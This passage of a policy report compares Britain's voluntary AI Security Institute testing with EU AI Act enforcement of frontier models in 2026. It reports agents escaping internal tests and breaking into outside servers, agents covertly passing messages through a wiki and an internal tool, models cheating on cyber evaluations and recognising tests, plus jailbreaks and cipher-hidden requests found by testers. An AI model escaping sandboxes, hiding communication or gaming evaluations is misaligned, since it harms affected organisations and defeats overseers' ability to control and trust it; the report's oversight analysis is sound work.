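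Later in the exchange, Maynard asked whether Britain could stop a model from being released. Narayan accepted that it could not, and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either. He thought the country had to prepare for these risks because it could not contain them completely. He also described Britain's ability to get access as "very tenuous", which proved accurate within about two months.

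### Tests in autumn 2026

Less is public about later models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An agent had attempted a real attack of this kind during AISI's July tests.

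The finding became public 25 days after the system card. The dates do not show whether AISI ran the test before or after release, or when it told OpenAI. AISI described the evaluation as new, so it may not have been ready in time. Still, anyone who started using GPT-6 Astra in early September would have done so without this information.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest example of a test the public knows almost nothing about. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that AISI was carrying out "rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, including Argon. He offered this as evidence that Britain had kept its access after the interruption in September. He gave no results, and did not say which version AISI had received or how much time it would have for testing. AISI published several reports over the next two weeks, on subjects including biological AI tools and its own July incident, but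 none on Argon.

There may be an innocent explanation, as testing takes time and some findings are too sensitive to publish. But Parliament has only the minister's word that the test is rigorous. For GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5, MPs could at least read what AISI found and what it could not finish.

### What testing has achieved

The strongest evidence for voluntary testing is that developers have fixed weaknesses that AISI found. In 2025 AISI tested the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent over several rounds. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only versions and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous requests. Whittaker explains in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI changed its products and how it enforces its policies and trains its filters.

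Anthropic also gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successive versions of the filters on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide a forbidden request in code or cipher, and Anthropic changed the filters' design in response. CAISI, rather than AISI, found a way to take control of a ChatGPT Agent session, though some accounts of this period combine the two institutes' work. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day.

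AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests in its three years, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each vulnerability was or how many the developers would have found themselves. There is also better evidence that AISI finds vulnerabilities than that the repairs work, because AISI can retest only if the developer gives it the chance, and with GPT-5.5 the second test failed.

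Other testers have also used AISI's methods. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks. A private firm, Trajectory Labs, later spent about five days using it against safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The firm found no universal jailbreak, though it had some success with single questions. This is a modest sign that safeguards have improved, but a determined attacker could spend much longer than five days.

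All of this work required unusually deep access, including access to tools and internal signals that the companies do not offer to customers. Supporters of the voluntary system can fairly point out that such access depends on willing help from the developer's engineers. A company that did only the minimum the law required might be much less useful to AISI, even if it never refused a test.

### What AISI cannot do

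Because AISI has no legal powers, it could not demand Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic declined to submit the model in September. The decision caused concern in Whitehall and inside the institute, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

AISI also cannot delay a release until it has finished testing. Anthropic released Fable 5 while the institute's testers were still improving their attack on its safeguards. Anthropic promised to keep working with them, and a company can strengthen its filters after launch. But in the meantime the public was using a model whose safeguards AISI had only partly tested.

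The developer also decides whether and how to fix the problems that testers find. OpenAI made several changes in response to the six-hour jailbreak, but it could lawfully have made smaller ones or none.

AISI cannot compel a company to disclose anything. It asks for internal test results, which it uses to check its own findings, but the developer decides what to hand over and what goes into the system card. AISI can publish separately, as it did on GPT-6 Astra, although the unpublished terms of its agreements may restrict what it says.

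Some limits of testing are scientific, and legal powers would not remove them. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. When AISI showed Mythos 5 pairs of records, one from real use and one an artificial copy, the model picked out the real one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than in real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

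AISI can test an open-weight model without anybody's permission, but only once it is public. In 2026 the institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So even if every American company submitted every model for testing, anyone might be able to download an open model with dangerous hacking abilities only a few months after AISI measured similar abilities in a closed one.

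## What does the EU AI Act require of frontier developers?

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a frontier model must tell the European Commission about it, test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer does this work itself and needs no official test or licence before release. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand evidence, order changes and impose fines. By early December it had requested information from more than 30 companies and had announced no fines.

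The duties fall on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever that company has its headquarters. A business that adapts another company's model takes on these duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

The Act sets duties for all general-purpose models and additional duties for those with systemic risk. Which duties apply depends largely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

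By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold of 10^25.

Compute is only a stand-in for ability. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the category if it has "high impact capabilities", which means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but better training methods can produce an equally dangerous model with less compute. AISI has the same difficulty in choosing which models to test. The Commission must update the threshold when technical progress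 makes that necessary, and says the figure is under review.

The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Pinsent Masons cites the Act's preamble, according to which training takes considerable planning, including reserving computing power in advance, so a developer should know that it will cross the threshold before it finishes the model. The AI Office can therefore learn of a frontier model while its developer is still training it.

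Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its abilities. The developer has to prove this, and if it does not persuade the Commission, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The Commission must publish a list of the models in this category and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

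The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the category, either when it discovers a model that the developer should have notified it about or when a model below the threshold has equivalent abilities or impact. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt a designation. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

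### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, including frontier models, and is mostly about information:

- The developer keeps technical documentation on the model and gives it to the authorities on request.
- It tells companies that build products on the model what they need to know about its abilities and limits.
- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
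- It publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

A company building a medical chatbot on someone else's model, for instance, needs to know the model's limits to judge whether it suits the job. If the company thinks the developer has broken the rules, it can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

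Developers of free and open-source models do not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, so the developer of a leading open-weight model has the same duties as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 contains the rules that matter most for public safety. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes a definition that limits "systemic risk" to risks that come specifically from the most advanced abilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. For example, a model that can help many people break into hospital networks could pose a systemic risk.

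The developer of such a model has four further duties, the first three of which appear in *Article 55*:

- It evaluates the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
- It assesses and reduces systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
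- It keeps track of serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- It gives the model, and the physical infrastructure the model runs on, an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers as hacking, manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear materials. This list overlaps heavily with what AISI tests for, though AISI does not test for threats to fundamental rights as such.

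Article 55 does not specify how dangerous a model may be, how long testing should last or how many days count as "undue delay". A developer could carry out every step it requires and still release a model that AISI's experts would find alarming.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice of July 2025 provides much of this detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security covers only those with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to take the following steps.

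Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, the developer finalises a safety framework, which is a written plan for managing the model's risks. The plan defines levels of risk, the safeguards needed at each level, and when the developer will run tests. The developer reviews it at least once a year. Before release, the developer has to conclude that the remaining risks are acceptable under criteria it wrote itself. The AI Office sees the plan and can object to it.

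By the time the developer releases the model, it sends the AI Office a **model report** with its test results, safeguards and reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore not have the full report when the public starts using the model.

Both the developer's own staff and independent experts have to test the model. The developer can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer chooses the independent evaluators, who can be private firms.

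**Incident deadlines.** The deadline for a first report depends on the harm, and runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

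The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

According to the Commission's guidance, the Code's safety chapter also requires developers to consider how autonomous a model is and how people will use it as an agent. This makes the Code better suited to the events of summer 2026 than rules about chatbots would have been.

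### Who signed the Code, and what refusal means

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

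A developer may lawfully refuse to sign the Code, but it still has the same duties. Article 55, quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, allows a developer to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a formal technical standard. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a standard has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. Meta must therefore still test its most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, but it has to explain its own methods instead of pointing to those in the Code.

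According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers that do not sign the Code can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

Developers that sign can still face enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic are both signatories, and the Commission has questioned them more closely than any other companies.

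### The Commission's powers since 2 August 2026

The duties on new general-purpose models began a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discussed testing and safeguards with developers. It still regards these as its first choice, and said beforehand that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". If talking does not work, it can now go further:

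- **Request information.** A company has a legal duty to answer a formal request. If it does not, the Commission can send a new request, after which the company risks a fine for failing to reply.
- **Evaluate the model.** The Commission can request access to a model and have it tested.
- **Require measures.** It can tell a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a particular risk.
- **Restrict, withdraw or recall the model.** These are the most drastic options, and they would stop or limit its supply in the EU.
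- **Fine the developer.** This is possible for breaking the rules themselves as well as for obstructing the Commission.

Withdrawal would have little effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
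|---|---|---|
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The €15 million maximum is 5% of the smaller company's annual turnover, while the €1.2 billion maximum is about 3% of the larger company's. The Commission can impose a lower fine, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

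A frontier developer could easily lose more from an order to withdraw its newest model than from a fine. Such an order is also much harder for the Commission to justify, since European businesses would lose a tool they may depend on.

### Older models

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Newer models must meet the rules from the day they are released.

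| When the model reached the EU market | Its duties apply from | The Commission can enforce them from |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| From 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | Its release | 2 August 2026 |
| On or after 2 August 2026 | Its release | Its release |

The extra time matters little for frontier models, because developers replace their best models within months. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both came out in 2026, so neither gets it. The extra time matters more for older open-weight models, which are less capable but which people can keep using for years.

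### No test or licence before release

A developer can release a frontier model in the EU without sending it to the AI Office first. It has to notify the Commission and, if it signed the Code, submit a report, but it does not have to wait for a reply. EU medicines law, by contrast, requires a company to get approval before it sells a new drug.

When the Commission wanted to examine new models with strong hacking abilities in May 2026, it had to negotiate for access. OpenAI offered it, but talks with Anthropic were not far enough along to say whether the Commission would get access, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in a report carried by KFGO. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* noted at the time that the Act did not require companies to submit models for government review before launch.

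The EU had also not decided who would examine the models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that Regnier named the EU's cybersecurity agency, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as possible recipients of access. By then, AISI had published its own evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models that had prompted the concern. For a few months, the EU had less access than the UK, even though only the EU had a binding law.

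Since August, the Commission has been able to back up a request for access to a model with a fine. But it has to decide to use that power in each case, and the AI Office normally learns about a model from the developer's documents. AISI routinely tries to test every important model.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the law in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the new enforcement powers began, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law did not postpone the whole Act, though its timing made that easy to assume.

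The main delay was to the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category from models with systemic risk. "High-risk" depends on what a system is used for, such as sorting job applications or assessing someone for a loan, so even a simple program can qualify. A frontier model can pose systemic risk before anyone has built a product on it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates.

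| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

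Before the Omnibus became law, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that delaying the high-risk rules would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the final law as a broad pause. A British minister could fairly cite the Omnibus as evidence that the EU found parts of its Act hard to apply on time, but the rules on frontier models are not among them.

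Some of the changes made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. When X's chatbot Grok was producing such images in January, the Commission had to open its investigation under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The office now supervises AI products as well as models when the same company makes both, so it is responsible for both ChatGPT and the OpenAI models behind it. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This saves a developer from dealing with a separate authority in each country, but it adds to the workload of an office that critics already considered too small.

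### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Judging by the requests, the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their Article 55 duties.

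Most of the companies that received information requests from the EU were asked about copyright rather than catastrophic risks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* specifies that this figure refers to the copyright questions. These questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

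The Commission sent questions about safety to a smaller group of developers, which it did not name. It asked how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the group left out some developers of advanced models because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

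By then the Commission also knew about the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed them to it before they became public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time" that such companies got their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously spoken in public of recalling models in connection with specific incidents. However, Regnier said a recall was for "extreme cases" and did not say that the summer's incidents qualified.

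In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). British officials in the same position could only have asked for more voluntary disclosure.

The questions became more detailed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

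Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these requests as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open them against both companies in December or possibly January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

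Any case will raise the difficult legal question of whether the Act's exemption for research covers the internal tests during which the models escaped. Lawyers told the press in October that the exemption could put such tests beyond the Commission's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly. Article 55 gives that argument some support, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its use.

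### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. Those 72 people have to supervise the developers of all general-purpose models, while AISI, which has no rules to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger risk management, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement. Touzet wanted them to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, without waiting for a major accident. Pour Demain, a policy group, also judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Both groups want tougher enforcement, so they can be expected to ask for more staff, but the Commission's own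 figures also show that the teams are small.

The Commission said before August that the AI Office had built the structures and skills it needed to use its powers, but it also proposed 38 more posts so that the office could "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". Even if all 38 went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would total 110 people, still well short of Pour Demain's figure. The posts also depend on the EU's budget for 2027. In the meantime, the office can draw on the 60 experts of the Scientific Panel and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies.

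Staff numbers matter because much of the evidence comes from the companies. Pour Demain, two other groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check these declarations, such as how much compute a company used or how its model performed in tests. Without such checks, the AI Office would have trouble telling whether a developer is as careful as its reports suggest.

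The Commission also faces political pressure. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers that the AI Office supervises most closely are American. Touzet thought the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years. That period runs until early February 2027, so the Commission's decision on OpenAI and Anthropic may well fall within it.

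## How would each system handle the same incident?

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased frontier model when one of its agents gets onto the internet and breaks into the servers of a software firm in Leeds. The agent copies part of a database containing records on people in Britain and Germany. The developer still wants to launch the model in Britain and the EU 30 days after discovering the breach.

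In Britain the developer could lawfully launch the model whatever AISI thought of it. The developer would not need permission in the EU either, but from launch day the Commission could demand evidence, order changes and impose fines. Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission could act on the break-in before the launch.

In this scenario, the developer normally cooperates with AISI, has signed the Code of Practice, and trained the model with enough computing power to put it in the EU's systemic-risk category. Being based in the US does not change its EU duties, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

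### During internal testing

No British AI law governs how a developer tests a model on its own premises. AISI may already have an early copy of the model and be running its own hacking tests, but it sees the developer's internal test runs only if the developer chooses to share them. The agent in this incident escaped from one of those internal runs.

The European Commission should at least know that the model exists, because the developer had to notify it when the model crossed the computing threshold. The Commission would not normally have test results yet.

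### Does the AI Act cover testing before launch?

On a plain reading, the EU AI Act does not cover an incident that happens during research, testing or development, because Article 2(8) exempts this work until the company puts the model on the market or into service. The Act's preamble extends the exemption to testing a future product, so it covers more than pure science. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

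But some of the developer's duties make little sense unless they start earlier:

- The Commission accepts that some duties relate to the development stage, according to a summary by Lexis+, a legal research service. They include notifying it of a model that will cross the computing threshold, documenting tests and reducing the sources of risk.
- The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines* reports.
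- Companies that sign the Code agree to judge whether the risks are acceptable before they go further with development, and again before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Code cannot override the Act, so a developer that signs it does not give the Commission powers that Article 2(8) withholds. One way to reconcile the texts is to read the duties as binding a developer only once its model is on the market, but then covering the model's whole history. On that reading, the developer would have no duty to the Commission on the day of the break-in but would have to give it a full account 30 days later. A company that never launched the model, such as OpenAI with its prototype, would never have to give that account.

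A Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the AI Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

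Scannell's argument fits the Act's wording better. The exemption depends on whether the company has supplied the model, and an accident is not a decision to supply it. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. The Commission's case rests more on the Act's purpose, since it would be odd for the law to cover a dangerous model's launch but not its attack on a European business. Even on the Commission's view, the Leeds case depends on the firm's German customers, because an effect on the EU market would be much harder to show if all its customers were British.

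The answer may also differ if the developer's staff were already using the model for their own work, such as writing code. Apollo Research, which studies and tests frontier models, interprets Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, even inside the company, though it sees some uncertainty about general-purpose models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they never released it.

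### When someone discovers the breach

In Britain, the first duties fall on the victim. The law firm HSF Kramer's analysis of the Hugging Face case, *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), explains that the usual data protection rules apply even if the attacker was software. The Leeds firm must report the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office, where feasible within 72 hours of learning of it. The office may also investigate whether the Leeds firm's security was good enough.

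Network security law may also apply. Britain's existing rules require operators of essential services and some digital companies to report significant incidents, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is meant to widen these duties. The EU's equivalent, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A firm with customers in several countries could have to meet several of these deadlines at once.

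No British AI law requires the developer to tell anyone. This matters most when the victim hasn't noticed the breach, as with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered. The 72 hours start only when the Leeds firm learns of the breach, so they might never start if the developer keeps quiet.

The developer could still face legal action in Britain:

- **Unauthorised access.** Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person must intend to get access and know that it is unauthorised. The developer's staff set up a test and did not intend a break-in.
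- **Impairing a computer.** Section 3 of the same Act covers people who cause an unauthorised act, and who are reckless about whether it will impair a computer. HSF Kramer doubts that it would apply if no human knew the agent was acting against an outside system.
- **A claim for damages.** The Leeds firm could argue that the developer designed the test carelessly or left out safeguards. Courts already know how to handle such claims, but they have not decided whether a company answers for its agent as an employer answers for an employee.

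The company that was attacked has a fixed deadline and faces questions about its security, while the company whose agent attacked it may have committed no offence.

If Article 55 applies, the EU also requires the developer to report a serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Code gives it five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, does not mention cybersecurity breaches, but it does cover breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Copying part of a customer database might qualify, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. A developer that had not signed the Code could more easily argue that the copying was not a serious incident.

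Commentators also disagree about whether a developer has to report a breach that occurs before a model's launch. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, for the think tank cep, finds no clear way to report such a breach to the AI Office. He points out that aviation's independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but says future incidents may not be.

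OpenAI's conduct suggests that companies have some discretion over what they report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the company reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but filed no formal report after outside researchers said its agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

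Press accounts conflict over whether OpenAI filed an EU incident report in another case, in which its agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that it did, while Euractiv reports that it did not. Both seem to rely on remarks by the same Commission spokesperson, so one of them may have misunderstood which incident he meant.

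A cautious developer would report the Leeds break-in anyway. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. But a developer may take a long time to notice a breach. Küsters describes how OpenAI's agents turned an internal software tool into a shared message board, which OpenAI discovered only about two months later, through an unrelated outage. The EU's Scientific Panel has raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

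### The month before launch

In Britain, AISI would probably ask for the latest version of the model and focus on how it behaves with network access. A month is long enough for AISI's more intensive testing if the developer hands the model over promptly. The developer could also refuse, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

If AISI found that the model often tried to break out, it could tell the developer and ministers, but Britain cannot make the developer wait. AISI could also help people outside the company prepare. Narayan told MPs that it shares what it learns with the National Cyber Security Centre and national security agencies so that they can protect critical infrastructure, according to the transcript in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

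Before launching in the EU, the developer has to complete the Code's steps, this time taking the break-in into account. Taylor Wessing explains that an American company also needs an EU-based representative who can check its compliance and deal with the AI Office. A company that already sells models in the EU should have one.

The developer would make most of the important judgements itself. It might decide that a better-sealed test network solves the problem and launch the model unchanged, while AISI or the AI Office might think the model's behaviour also needed work. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that even with access to documents and models, the AI Office would judge compliance against definitions that companies partly write themselves. Companies also do not have to disclose their reasons for choices such as when to stop testing.

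It is less clear whether the Commission could examine the model itself during this month. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The official's promise not to enforce during testing suggests that it would do so only in unusual cases. An escape that affected German customers might be one, but the developer could challenge the decision to evaluate under Article 2(8).

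The Commission has already asked about this stage. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the Commission's first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company can answer that question without conceding that the Commission could have ordered it to change a test.

### Launch day

On day 30 the developer can release the model in both markets. In Britain, it doesn't have to file anything with AISI when it does so, and it takes on no new safety duties specific to frontier models. In the EU, the developer can no longer rely on the testing exemption for the model it is selling. It has to send the AI Office at least an interim report, and the Commission can use all its powers, including restricting the model.

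The Commission seems unlikely to impose a restriction after one break-in if the developer has fixed its test network and reported promptly. It has described recalls as a measure for extreme cases, so it would more probably ask further questions. A developer worried about those questions could launch in Britain first and enter the EU later.

If the developer published the model's weights, neither side could retrieve the copies, though the EU's safety duties would still apply.

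### If it happens again

Suppose that two months after launch, a customer's agent running on the same model breaks into another company. In Britain the same general laws apply, but the customer is now another possible defendant. If the customer told the agent to attack, the computer misuse offences are much easier to prove. If not, the new victim could sue the developer, which would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Ministers could still only ask the developer to withdraw the model.

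The EU is in its strongest position here because nobody can argue that the model is still in testing, and harm to European customers would give the Commission a clear reason to act. It could demand the records of both incidents, run its own evaluation, order better safeguards or fine the developer, but the second company would already have been harmed.

### Seeing the model early and being able to act

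The UK government may get to examine a frontier model before release, but it has no frontier AI law to use against the developer if the results are bad. The EU has such a law but does not routinely examine models before release.

This was still broadly true in early December 2026, apart from the powers British ministers sought in October. Narayan said that month that AISI would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Euronews reported in September that the EU had to wait months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which might give the EU the early access it lacks.

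The two systems differ less than they first appear to, because Britain's early access depends on developers' consent and the EU's powers are weakest during internal testing, when the summer's break-ins happened. AISI could help by passing its findings to the AI Office, but developers might share less with AISI if the EU could use those findings in an enforcement case.

### The two systems compared

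| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Often, if the developer agrees | No routine access; power to demand it during testing is disputed |
| Incident reporting | Victims report under data and network security law; no AI-specific duty on developers | Similar duties on victims; developers must also report serious incidents, but it is unclear whether this covers testing |
| Outside verification | AISI tests the model, with the time and access the developer allows | The Code expects independent evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can run its own tests |
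| Power to stop a release | None specific to frontier AI | No approval needed before launch; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards |
| Internal use | General law only | Testing is largely exempt; use inside the company is disputed |
| Open-weight models | AISI can test them once they are public | Full duties if they pose systemic risk, but no way to recall downloaded copies |
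| Foreign developers | Take part in testing by choice | Same duties as European developers, plus a representative in the EU |
| Penalties | None for refusing AISI; possible prosecution or damages under general law | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

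## Why was Britain's frontier AI bill never introduced?

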